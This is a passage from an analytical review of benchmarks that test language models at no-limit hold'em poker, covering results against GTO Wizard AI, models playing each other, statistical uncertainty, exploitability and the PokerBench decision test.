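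The other kind of confidence interval gives an exact guarantee, but its width depends on the most a player can win or lose in one hand. With stacks of 200 big blinds, reaching a margin of ±5 bb/100 takes at least 59,000 hands, however little the results vary. AIVAT therefore helped much less with this kind of interval, and reaching ±1 bb per hand took only 1.37 times as many hands with raw chip results as with AIVAT-corrected ones. Even that comparison is not fully exact for no-limit hold'em, because a corrected result can exceed the stack and nobody has yet proved a limit on its size.

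## Testing a language model against a near-equilibrium opponent

A language model plays poker by reading a text description of the hand and writing back an action, without computing a strategy in advance, so anyone who can send it messages can have it play. In March 2026, Marc-Antoine Provost and three colleagues at GTO Wizard, a poker-training company, tested 15 configurations of language models this way and reported the results in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Each configuration played against the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI.

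### The opponent and the match

GTO Wizard AI combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks trained by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands. Like DeepStack, it computes its strategy during the hand, so it can respond to any bet size. It was designed as a general poker program that also plays tournaments and tables with more than two players.

In 2022, it beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. The researchers don't define the ±4.1, but even if it is one standard error, the lead is nearly five times as large. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 4.5 bb/100, possibly against a different version.

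A language model's match against GTO Wizard AI proceeds as follows:

1. Both players start every hand with the usual 200 big blinds.
2. When the model has to act, it receives a prompt with its cards, the public cards, the pot, both stacks, every action so far in the hand, and the legal actions with the smallest and largest bet allowed.
3. The model replies with one or two sentences of reasoning, an action and, for a bet or raise, an amount.
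4. GTO Wizard AI responds, and the hand continues under the usual rules.
5. After 5,000 hands, the company's server reports the chips won and the AIVAT score, which corrects for luck.

The prompt tells the model that it is an expert player facing a solver that approximates a Nash equilibrium, and that its only goal is to maximize expected value. The prompt contains no strategy advice, and the model has no calculator or other tools, a setup known as default prompting. The prompt also leaves out earlier hands, so the model can't learn about its opponent during the match.

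Running 14 of the configurations cost $5,208 and took 1,930 hours. More than a third of the cost came from GPT-5.4 at its Extra High reasoning setting, which lets the model write more intermediate text before it answers. This configuration averaged 7.6 minutes and 38 cents per hand. The cheapest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, played all 5,000 hands for $3.27.

### The scores of March 2026

The researchers also tested four trivial players. One always folds, one always checks or calls, one always goes all-in, and one chooses at random. The table gives all results in bb/100.

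| Player | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Chips won or lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, Extra High reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, Extra High reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, High reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 | $177 |
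| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 | $72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 | $123 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 | $59 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 | – |
| Grok 4, High reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 | $612 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | −58.7 | $34 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159.1 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 | $403 |
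| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190.2 | $3 |
| Always check or call | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 | – |
| Random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 | – |
| Always all-in | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332.4 | – |

Every model lost after the correction for luck. GPT-5.3 lost least, but its lead over GPT-5.4 is only 1.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 4.8, so the test doesn't show which is better. Confirming a difference that small would take roughly 136,000 hands per model and cost about $80,000 at these prices. The two Claude models are also within the margin of error of GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3's lead of 14.8 bb/100 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

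The player that folds every hand is a baseline for the other scores. It lost less than the theoretical 75 bb/100 because it won half a big blind whenever GTO Wizard AI folded as dealer. The scores of GPT-5.4 without reasoning, GPT-4o and Grok 4 can't be distinguished from this baseline. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have more than halved its losses by folding every hand. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 would also have done better by folding, although they are three years newer.

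The researchers emphasize the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 in less than three years. Their results for GPT-5.4 suggest that reasoning explains only part of this progress. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 79 bb/100 less than GPT-4, and Extra High reasoning reduced the loss by another 40. But more reasoning doesn't always produce a measurable gain. For GPT-5.3, the Extra High setting cost 3.6 times as much as High and improved the score by 2.1, less than half a standard error.

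Claude Opus 4.6, like GPT-5.4, finished ahead in chips and fell behind only after the correction for luck.

### What the ± means

The researchers' main table gives GPT-5.3's score as −16 ± 3 and Grok 4's as −60 ± 15.1, and its caption describes every ± as the standard deviation of the match. The appendix lists the standard deviation of each player's total score, expressed per 100 hands, which is the standard error of the win rate. For 13 players, the main table's margin is 1.96 times the appendix figure, which makes it a 95% interval, but for five versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, the two figures are the same.

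The most likely explanation is that someone forgot to multiply the five GPT figures by 1.96. If so, the 95% margin for GPT-5.3 is about ±6, and the main table makes the GPT-5 models look twice as precisely measured as the others. *PokerSkill* also treats the appendix figures as single standard errors. However, the researchers ranked players by the lower end of the 95% interval and put GPT-5.4 without reasoning above the folding player, which is correct only if the 6.9 in the appendix is already the full 95% margin. None of the comparisons above depends on which reading is right.

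GPT-4o's score also differs between the tables, at −64.9 in one and −60.9 in the other. The luck corrections in the appendix add up to −60.9, apart from rounding.

### Later scores and missing ones

*PokerSkill* tested two newer models with default prompting in April and May 2026, using the same opponent and at least 5,000 hands. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored −13.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −17.0, with a standard error of 2.8. Each is the best result for its model family, but neither is a statistically significant improvement on the March scores.

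*PokerSkill* calls these results a "scaling paradox" because GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5.3, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. It suggests that considering more factors may make it harder for a model to choose among them. But even the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is only about one standard error, so luck alone could explain the order.

The paper also compares these scores with the loss of 19.4 by Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner. The best models with default prompting did about as well as Slumbot. The comparison is indirect because Slumbot played in 2022, and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since then. The benchmark also provides no human results, so the scores don't show how far the models are from professional level.

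All of these scores date from spring 2026. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* is meant to list current scores, along with the version of GTO Wizard AI that each model played. In June 2026, GTO Wizard announced on the page that no model had won, but the results table was still empty. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at heads-up no-limit, but only from matches between language models. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published scores for these models against GTO Wizard AI.

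Win rates depend on the opponent, so a score against other language models can't replace a test against a near-equilibrium opponent. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22.3 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI but won 17.6 from other language models in *Game Arena* (2026), where stacks were 100 big blinds.

### Misread cards

Because the models had to give reasons, the researchers could check whether the models had read their cards correctly. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking unsuited cards for suited ones (two cards that share a suit) or the reverse. Suited cards are worth more because they make flushes more often. The mistake mostly happened before the flop and then carried through the rest of the hand. With the ace of hearts and the six of spades, for example, GPT-5.3 gave "strong suited playability" as one reason for raising.

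The notation may be part of the cause. The prompt writes the six of spades as "6s", but poker players write "A6s" for an ace and a six of the same suit. In all five examples of this error in the appendix, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second card is a spade, so the written hand ends in "s". If the notation is the cause, writing out the suits could prevent many of these errors, and the errors are weak evidence of how well a model reasons about hidden cards.

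Some worse mistakes came from misreading the cards. GPT-4 counted five fives on a board that had three, though a deck has only four. Gemini 3 Pro misread a queen and two jacks as two queens and a jack. *PokerSkill* quotes Claude Opus 4.6 describing its hand as a king and a queen with "complete air with no pair", when it held a four and a seven on a board of five, four, three, four, three. The paper describes the real hand as three fours, but with the two threes it is a full house.

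The researchers think that misreadings explain some, but not all, of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.3's losses probably came mostly from hands it read correctly but played badly. It misread about two hands in every 100 and lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, so it would have to lose about 8 big blinds on each misread hand for misreadings to account for the whole loss. Confusing suited and unsuited cards is unlikely to lose that much on average.

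### Raises that reveal the hand

The researchers also charted what the models do with each starting hand. As dealer, GPT-5.3 raised and folded too rarely. When an opposing dealer raised first, it re-raised with only the very best hands and called with almost everything else.

An opponent who knows this can fold most hands to a re-raise, so GPT-5.3 wins less with its best cards. Its calls also reveal information, because a player who always re-raises with aces and kings can't have them after calling. The opponent can then bet large later in the hand with less risk of facing a very strong hand. GTO Wizard AI avoids both problems by sometimes calling with strong hands and re-raising with weaker ones.

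In the charts, the language models mix their actions much less. The researchers conclude that the models try to find the best action for the cards they hold and don't consider the whole range of hands they might have. They expect this to make the models highly exploitable.

The charts are good evidence that the models' play is predictable overall, but they may be less reliable for individual hands. If they come from the match's 5,000 hands, the model was dealer in about 2,500 and would have held any particular suited hand, such as a queen and nine, only seven or eight times. A player who raises with that hand 70% of the time would raise the first seven times in 8% of matches, so a cell may show no mixing by chance.

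The prompt also gives the models little reason to mix. It asks them to maximize their expected value against a solver that approximates an equilibrium. The solver never adapts, so a player gains nothing by being unpredictable. The charts therefore don't show whether the models could play a balanced strategy if asked. The *Game Arena* prompt, by contrast, tells models to follow an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit their opponent.

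### Mistakes that the score misses

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* distinguishes two kinds of mistakes. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take in that situation and that loses money even against a perfect opponent who doesn't adapt. Folding a full house to a small bet is one example. A frequency mistake is taking an action too often or too rarely when an equilibrium player would take it some of the time.

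In rock-paper-scissors, the only possible mistakes are frequency mistakes. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. A player who always chooses rock would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the pattern and chose paper. Against an equilibrium opponent, the same player wins, loses and draws equally often, and averages zero. A player who mixes perfectly also averages zero, so results against this opponent can't show which player is better, however many rounds are played.

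The same thing happens in poker for a mathematical reason. Against a fixed equilibrium opponent, a player's expected loss per hand, compared with perfect play, is

Σ_I r(I) · Σₐ p(a) · [v(I) − q(I, a)]

Here r(I) is the probability that play reaches information set I, and p(a) is the probability that the player takes action a there. The value of the best action is v(I), and q(I, a) is the value of action a if the player makes no mistakes afterwards. An equilibrium player mixes only equally good actions, so the bracket is zero for each of them, and how often the player chooses each one doesn't affect the sum. Only expected-value mistakes add to it. For example, a mistake that loses 2 big blinds and happens in one hand out of 20 adds 10 bb/100.

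GPT-5.3's re-raises resemble a Kuhn poker strategy in which the first player bets with every king and never bluffs with a jack. That player loses nothing by doing this until the opponent adjusts, so a test like this benchmark would give the player a perfect score. The researchers' most detailed criticism of the models' strategy is therefore largely about a weakness that their scores don't measure.

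The separation is less exact in practice because GTO Wizard AI only approximates an equilibrium. Two actions that should be equally good may differ slightly in value against it, so choosing between them at the wrong frequencies can slightly raise or lower a model's score.

The losses in the table still set a minimum for each model's exploitability, apart from sampling error. An equilibrium player at least breaks even against anyone over both seats, so a model that loses 16 bb/100 to any opponent is exploitable for at least that much. Its exploitability could be far higher, as local best response (LBR) showed for Slumbot and other programs that had done well in competition.

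The benchmark also can't show whether a model is good at exploiting other players' mistakes. GTO Wizard AI makes few large mistakes and doesn't adapt its play based on earlier hands. A model gets no credit for being able to recognize a weak opponent's habits and win heavily from them. The researchers plan to add opponent modelling, which would let the benchmark also penalize models for taking an action too often or too rarely.

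### How many queries exploitability would take

The game is too large for an exact best-response calculation, and even local best response (LBR) needs the opponent's action probabilities for every possible hand. A poker program can look these up or calculate them for all hands at once. A language model needs a separate prompt for each hand and replies with one action instead of probabilities, so the tester has to repeat each prompt to estimate how often the model would choose each action. With 100 repetitions, the estimated frequency of an action that the model takes half the time has a standard error of five percentage points.

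A rough count for one hand of poker could look like this:

1. Assume that the model could hold about 1,000 pairs of cards and acts three times. Tracking its range then requires its response in 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 situations.
2. Assume that LBR considers 56 bet sizes at each of two decisions. To calculate how often the model would fold to each bet, it needs the response in another 2 × 56 × 1,000 = 112,000 situations.
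3. The total is 115,000 situations per hand, or 115 million for a test of 1,000 hands.
4. With 100 repetitions, the test requires 11.5 billion queries.

If GPT-5.3 also made about three decisions per hand in the benchmark, each decision cost about 7 cents. At that price, the full test would cost around $800 million. Querying the model only once in each situation would reduce this to $8 million, but the tester would have to assume that the model always makes the same choice in the same situation.

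Testers can save much more by restricting LBR to folding and calling, which eliminates step 2. With one query per situation, a test of 1,000 hands would then take 3 million queries and cost about $210,000. This simple version beat the competition programs by large margins, so it might reveal large weaknesses in a language model too, but testers could conclude little from a small win or a loss.

Some language models can report the probability of each word they write, so testers wouldn't need to repeat queries. This doesn't work well for reasoning models, because the reported probability depends on the intermediate text the model has just written, which might be different next time. Testers could also save queries before the flop by treating hands that differ only by a swap of suits as the same, but the misread spades suggest that language models may play such hands differently.

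Training a program to beat the model would avoid asking it about cards it doesn't hold, but might take a great many hands. A million hands would cost about $208,000 against GPT-5.3, and would take more than 14 years against GPT-5.4 if played one at a time.

A less demanding approach is to guess at a weakness and write a strategy that attacks it, such as one that folds most hands to GPT-5.3's re-raises. The strategy could play ordinary matches against the model, and the strategy's known action probabilities would be enough for AIVAT. A win would give a lower bound on the model's exploitability, but a failed attack would show only that the guess was wrong or the strategy was badly written.

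### A private opponent

GTO Wizard owns the opponent, runs the matches and calculates the scores. Its researchers wrote the paper, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to the strategies that the models fail to beat. Outside researchers can apply to play against the program, but they can't inspect its strategy.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* describes GTO Wizard AI's strategy as having "close to zero exploitability" but reports no measurement of it. The main evidence is the win over Slumbot, but the competition programs showed that match results are weak evidence of low exploitability. If GTO Wizard AI has a serious weakness, a language model could in principle score above zero by exploiting it, without playing close to an equilibrium.

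The company also supplies the AIVAT corrections, and outsiders can't tell from a published score whether those corrections meet the conditions for being unbiased. Li and colleagues, who used the platform for 71,439 hands, recommend that evaluators publish the corrected result of every hand and explain how and when they trained the value function.

The published table allows a limited check for bias in the luck corrections. If they are unbiased, the luck-adjusted results and the chip results should agree on average, even though they differ widely for individual players. Across the 19 players, the chip results are lower by an average of 1.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of about 6. This shows no sign of bias, but a bias of only a few big blinds per 100 hands would be too small to detect.

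## Ranking language models by playing them against each other

Testing a language model against GTO Wizard AI doesn't reward it for noticing another player's weaknesses. Several organizers have therefore had models play each other and ranked them by their winnings or finishing places. Kelly (2026) supports such contests in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, arguing that poker requires models to manage risk and adapt to their opponents' styles, and that the test gets harder as the competitors improve. But a model's winnings also depend on luck and on who else is playing.

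### What a $36,691 profit is worth

PokerBattle.ai took place over five days in autumn 2025. The developer Max Pavlov had nine models play a no-limit cash game, each with a bankroll of $100,000 in play money. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and Grok with $28,796. Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll.

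Converting these profits into win rates requires the big blind, which was $20. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* gives the blinds as $10/$20, and van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* also describes a single $10/$20 game, although TechRadar's "$10 and $20 tables" could mean two different stakes. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists 3,799 hands for each of the top three players. o3's profit of $36,691 was therefore 1,835 big blinds, or 48.3 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Claude won 44.3 bb/100 and Grok won 37.9.

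To find the standard error, we also need the standard deviation per hand. Pluribus's chip results imply 8.8 bb at six-player tables. Heads-up results vary more, and Burch and colleagues measured about 13 bb with stacks of 100 big blinds. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a program won 33 ± 19 mbb/hand against Slumbot over a million hands, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The standard deviation would be 19 bb per hand if the ± is one standard error, or about 10 bb if it is a 95% interval.

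| Assumed standard deviation per hand | Standard error of o3's win rate | o3's win rate, in standard errors | o3's lead over Claude, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 bb (six players) | 14.3 bb/100 | 3.4 | 0.20 |
| 13 bb (heads-up, 100 bb stacks) | 21.1 bb/100 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 19 bb (heads-up, 200 bb stacks) | 30.8 bb/100 | 1.6 | 0.09 |

The six-player figure is closest to PokerBattle's format, but it may be too low, because TechRadar describes the models as too aggressive. Even with this figure, the $3,050 gap between first and second place is almost no evidence that the winner was the better player. If o3 and Claude were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large in about five contests out of six. Confirming a true difference of that size would take about 370,000 hands.

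The evidence that o3 was better than the average player in the game is stronger. But o3's result is the best of nine, and if all nine players were equally good, the luckiest would still win about 21 bb/100 on average, assuming the smallest standard deviation in the table, or 31 assuming the median one. The top three models together won $99,128, almost exactly what Llama lost, so their profits might have been much smaller without such a weak opponent.

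### Kaggle's 900,000 hands

In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions, removed much more of the luck. They held a knockout tournament for the public but ranked the models by a round robin, in which every model plays every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had announced the same rule for an earlier chess event, because many matches between each pair give a more reliable ranking than a knockout.

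Ten models played a round robin. Each pair played 20,000 hands heads-up, with stacks reset to 100 big blinds after every hand. As *Game Arena* explains, the organizers divided the hands into sequences of 100 and dealt each sequence twice, with the seats and cards swapped. During a sequence, each model could read the full record of the earlier hands, including both players' hole cards, even if someone had folded.

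| Model | Result (bb/100) | Raises as dealer | Folds to a dealer's raise | Re-raises a dealer's raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
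| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against all nine opponents, while GPT-5 mini lost more than it would have by folding every hand. Each model played 180,000 hands, so a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand gives a standard error of about 3 bb/100, or less with duplicate deals. GPT-5.2's lead over o3 is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily be luck.

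Results for a single pair of models are less certain, with a standard error of up to 9 bb/100. Kaggle ran as many hands for lopsided pairs as for close ones, and the organizers plan to concentrate future hands on pairs that are hard to separate.

### Ten seats and rising blinds

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had ten models play at one table. In all, 17 models played 20,000 hands, split into games of 100 hands. Each model started a game with 100 big blinds and carried its stack over from hand to hand, and any model that lost all its chips was out of the game.

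Vals AI found that a model could finish first in one seating and go out early in another. To reduce the effect of luck, it prepared ten fixed sets of cards and played each with ten different seatings, so the first ten models played 100 games. Later models played at least 50 games each, some with cards from earlier games.

The ranking uses TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from the order in which players finish. GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,131.8, and DeepSeek V3.2 in reasoning mode had 1,090.3. If Vals AI kept TrueSkill's usual assumption about the luck in a single game, GPT-5.2 would finish above DeepSeek in only about 57% of games.

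Ranking players by finishing place rewards different play from ranking them by heads-up winnings. A player who folds every hand loses 15 big blinds per 100 hands at a ten-player table, compared with 75 heads-up. In one of Vals AI's games, a player who only folded would finish with about 85 big blinds, ahead of everyone who had gone broke. This may help explain why Gemini 3 Flash, which played cautiously, came third at Vals AI but only sixth at Kaggle. Vals AI describes GPT-5.2 as only marginally better than Grok 4.1 Fast, which came ninth out of ten at Kaggle.

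*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) had seven models play short tournaments. There were 50 sessions of 20 hands each, or 1,000 hands in total, although the abstract mentions "50 sessions of 1,000 hands". Every player started each session with $1,000. The big blind rose from $10 to $100 in four steps during a session, so the same win in big blinds was worth ten times as much at the end as at the start.

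Claude Opus 4.6 finished $15,730 ahead, Grok 4 won $3,705, and the other five lost money. Claude's profit is about three standard errors above zero, but $3,475 of it came from one session, and its median session earned only $75. Claude's lead over Grok was $12,025, with a standard error of about $6,300 based on the session results, so it falls just short of statistical significance.

Singla and colleagues also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine skills: bet sizing, bluffing, reading opponents, composure, adaptability, prediction, mixing of actions, factual accuracy and awareness of position. Grok had the highest average, 0.61, and Claude came fifth with 0.58. The researchers conclude that a ranking by chips alone misjudges the models. But the 95% intervals for all seven averages overlap, so the scores don't establish a different order.

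Some of the scoring is also doubtful. The factual accuracy score counts any card a model mentions as a hallucination unless the card is on the board or in the model's hand, even when the model is discussing what an opponent might hold. In the researchers' main example, Kimi K2 holds the queen and jack of hearts on a board with three more hearts. It correctly says it has a flush, but the researchers call this a hallucination.

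### Why the order depends on the field

Grok 4 lost 60 bb/100 against GTO Wizard AI, about twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro and nearly three times as much as Claude Opus 4.5. It finished ahead of both in Kaggle's test. The two tests used different stacks and prompts, which may explain part of the reversal. Grok's style may explain more of it, because a player who re-raises 57% of the time wins many pots from opponents who fold too often, but a near-equilibrium opponent continues with the right hands.

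Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents at Kaggle. It finished third because it won by large margins, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, which accounted for about two thirds of all the chips lost in the round robin. Grok averaged 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) across its nine opponents, so its nine results add up to 9 × 27.1 = 244 bb/100. If it won that much from GPT-5 mini, it broke even against the other eight combined.

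The middle of the table might also look different without GPT-5 mini, which won most of its matches against both Gemini models and lost to the other seven opponents. Suppose it broke even in chips against the two Gemini models and lost 122 bb/100 to each of the others. With it removed, Claude Opus 4.5 would average +4.6 against the remaining eight opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.8, and Gemini 3 Flash +6.2. Gemini 3 Flash would then move from sixth place to fourth.

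In a round robin, every model at least plays the same number of hands against the weakest player, but at a shared table, as in PokerBattle, the weak player's chips go to whichever models happen to be in its largest pots. A small field can also produce very large win rates. In *LLM Poker Arena*, a contest among six models, a GPT-5 model won 143 bb/100, three times GPT-5.2's rate at Kaggle.

Kuhn poker can isolate the skill of taking chips from weak players. Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium strategy except that they always fold a queen to a bet. A first player who never opens with a bet, which is an equilibrium strategy, still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the first player instead bluffs with every jack, the average loss on each jack falls from one chip to half a chip. This raises the first player's result by 1/6 of a chip per hand, from a loss of 1/18 to a gain of 1/9.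 A contest that includes a weak player can therefore distinguish the two strategies, but a test like GTO Wizard's can't, because both lose exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent.

The ranking can also depend on how many players of each kind take part. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 bb/100, so all three average zero. If a second copy of B enters, A averages +6.7 and C averages −6.7, although no player has changed strategy. Kaggle's results probably contain such a cycle. GPT-5 mini beat both Gemini models and lost to seven other models, so there is a cycle if either Gemini model beat any of those seven. This is likely because Gemini 3 Flash finished with a profit.

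### What the contests show about adaptation, risk and progress

Kaggle's organizers argue that older computer competitions avoided the problem of adapting to an opponent by treating every hand separately. Their own format makes learning about an opponent easier than in ordinary poker, because every hand is revealed. A model is also the dealer in 50 of the 100 hands, so it can see the opponent respond to a raise up to 50 times. That is enough to distinguish Gemini 3 Pro, which folds 44% of the time, from GPT-5.2, which folds 8%, but not Claude Opus 4.5 from GPT-5 mini.

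But a win rate averaged over all 100 hands doesn't show whether a model adapted, because a strong fixed strategy could earn the same amount. Researchers could compare each model's win rates in the first and last 50 hands of each sequence. With 90,000 hands in each half, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 bb/100, so a large improvement would be visible. If both players adapted equally well, however, neither's win rate would rise. A clearer test would have the same model play a fixed opponent with and without the record of earlier hands.

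Singla and colleagues tried a comparison of this kind with three models, which played ten sessions of ten hands with notes from earlier play and ten without. The results don't show whether memory helps. GPT-5.4 earned $115 more per session in one condition and Kimi K2 earned $109 more in the other, but none of the differences was statistically significant. It is also unclear which condition favored GPT-5.4, because it did better with the notes according to the main text, but better without them according to the label on the table of session results.

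TechRadar says the PokerBattle models were learning about their opponents in real time. The final profits can't confirm this because no comparison group played without information from earlier hands.

Whether the claim about risk holds depends on what risk means. Kaggle instructs models to maximize expected value and resets their stacks after every hand, so a model has no reason to protect its bankroll. Its contest therefore measures whether a model can judge uncertain bets. In the contests run by Vals AI and by Singla and colleagues, going broke does hurt a model's result, but they ran too few games to distinguish models of similar strength.

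Kelly is right that a contest gets harder as its players improve, but this also makes progress harder to see. Kaggle's scores always add up to zero, so if every model improved equally, the table would stay the same. The organizers roughly calibrate their chess ratings against the program Stockfish, but the poker win rates have no such outside reference. In heads-up poker, the models' win rates against each other would also shrink towards zero as they approached equilibrium play.

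A fixed set of opponents that included weak players would reward exploitation and still allow comparisons over time. An honours thesis by Li (2026) uses a similar design, testing a language-model player against Slumbot and then comparing how much each wins against imperfect opponents. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, instead has models write the programs that play.

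## Scoring single decisions and stated reasons

A win rate combines the quality of thousands of decisions with the luck of the cards, and it doesn't show which decisions were bad. Researchers can instead give a language model separate situations and compare each choice with a solver's. At about three decisions a hand, a test of 11,000 situations takes about as many queries as a heads-up match of 3,700 hands. After that many hands, a win rate in chips has a standard error of about 21 bb/100, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against GTO Wizard AI. The share of correct choices in the test has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, because the luck of later cards doesn't affect it. Researchers can also break the score down by betting round or type of decision to find where a model goes wrong.

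### PokerBench

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 situations from before the flop and 10,000 from after it, all from six-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. The researchers took the pre-flop answers from GTO Wizard's strategies and computed the others with a solver called WASM-Postflop. They chose the situations as follows:

1. Before the flop, keep only hands with at most two raises.
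2. Sort flops into 11 types, such as one high card with two low, unconnected cards of other suits. Draw the same number from each type.
3. Choose turn cards that add variety. If the flop has two hearts, for example, some turn cards complete a flush and others don't.
4. Keep only private cards with which the solver chooses one action more than half the time. That action becomes the correct answer.
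5. Balance the answers, so that folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising are each correct in a quarter of the situations.

Without the last step, a model that always folded would score nearly 90%. Action accuracy measures how often a model picks the right kind of action, and exact match also requires the right bet size.

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. Among models not trained on the task, GPT-4 did best, with 65.5% action accuracy and 53.6% exact match. Llama-3-70B reached 49.8% and 39.2%. The researchers then trained the smaller Llama-3-8B on 110,000 other situations with solver answers, which raised its action accuracy from 40.0% to 80.6%. These overall scores are close to the simple average of the pre-flop and post-flop scores, so the 1,000 pre-flop situations together seem to count about as much as the 10,000 post-flop ones.

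Zhuang and colleagues tested whether a higher score means better play by having three versions of the trained model play heads-up matches of 50,000 hands. The versions came from different points in training and had action accuracies of 61%, 70% and 81%. The version with the higher score won every match, by 25 to 51 bb/100. If the standard deviation is 13 bb per hand, the standard error is about 6 bb/100, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But the three versions learned from the same data and probably shared many tendencies, so the matches are weaker evidence that the score can rank unrelated models.

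In the only match between unrelated models, however, GPT-4 beat the best trained version by 22 bb/100 despite scoring 15 points lower. Zhuang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to "donking", which means betting into an opponent who took the lead in the previous round. Near-equilibrium players seldom do this, so the move was unfamiliar to the trained model, and GPT-4 won every hand in which it tried it. They also found GPT-4 too aggressive and the trained model too passive, a combination that happened to favor GPT-4.

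This explanation may be right, but GPT-4's lead could easily be due to chance. The match lasted only 1,000 hands because of the cost, so the standard error is about 41 bb/100, nearly twice the lead. Establishing a lead of that size would take about 13,000 hands.

### Full marks for an exploitable strategy

An equilibrium player often randomizes between actions, but PokerBench accepts only one as correct. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that people and language models naturally look for the single best action.

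Kuhn poker shows how far this can distort a score. The second player has six decisions, four of which have a fixed answer at equilibrium. In the other two, the player bluffs with a jack after a pass one time in three and calls a bet with a queen one time in three. PokerBench's rule would keep both decisions and count passing and folding as correct, because the player chooses each of these two thirds of the time. The table lists the scores of three strategies under this rule, with the six decisions counted equally, and their results in chips per hand.

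| Second player's strategy | Score | Against an equilibrium player | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs with a jack, never calls with a queen | 100% | +1/18 | −1/6 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 89% | +1/18 | +1/18 |
| Always bluffs with a jack, always calls with a queen | 67% | +1/18 | −1/6 |

Two of the three strategies are exploitable, and one of those gets full marks. The only safe strategy loses 11 points for mixing correctly. All three do equally well against an equilibrium player. The last row is a counterexample to Zhuang and colleagues' argument that a player must succeed on their test to minimize losses against an equilibrium opponent. Their argument holds only where the solver's other actions are worse.

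A right-or-wrong score also doesn't measure how much each mistake loses. Suppose one model picks an action 0.02 bb worse than the best in 20 of 100 situations, while another makes two mistakes, each 10 bb worse than the best. The first model scores 80% and loses 0.4 bb in total, while the second scores 98% and loses 20 bb. Scoring by expected value would fix this, but PokerBench publishes only the solver's action, without the value of the alternatives, as Abhinav Sattiraju notes in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* (2026).

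The test also omits decisions in which the solver chooses no action more than 50% of the time, where good mixing matters most. It assumes that everyone has followed the solver up to that point, but in a real hand, a model's earlier mistake or an opponent's unusual bet can lead to a situation the test doesn't cover.

### Does one score measure one skill?

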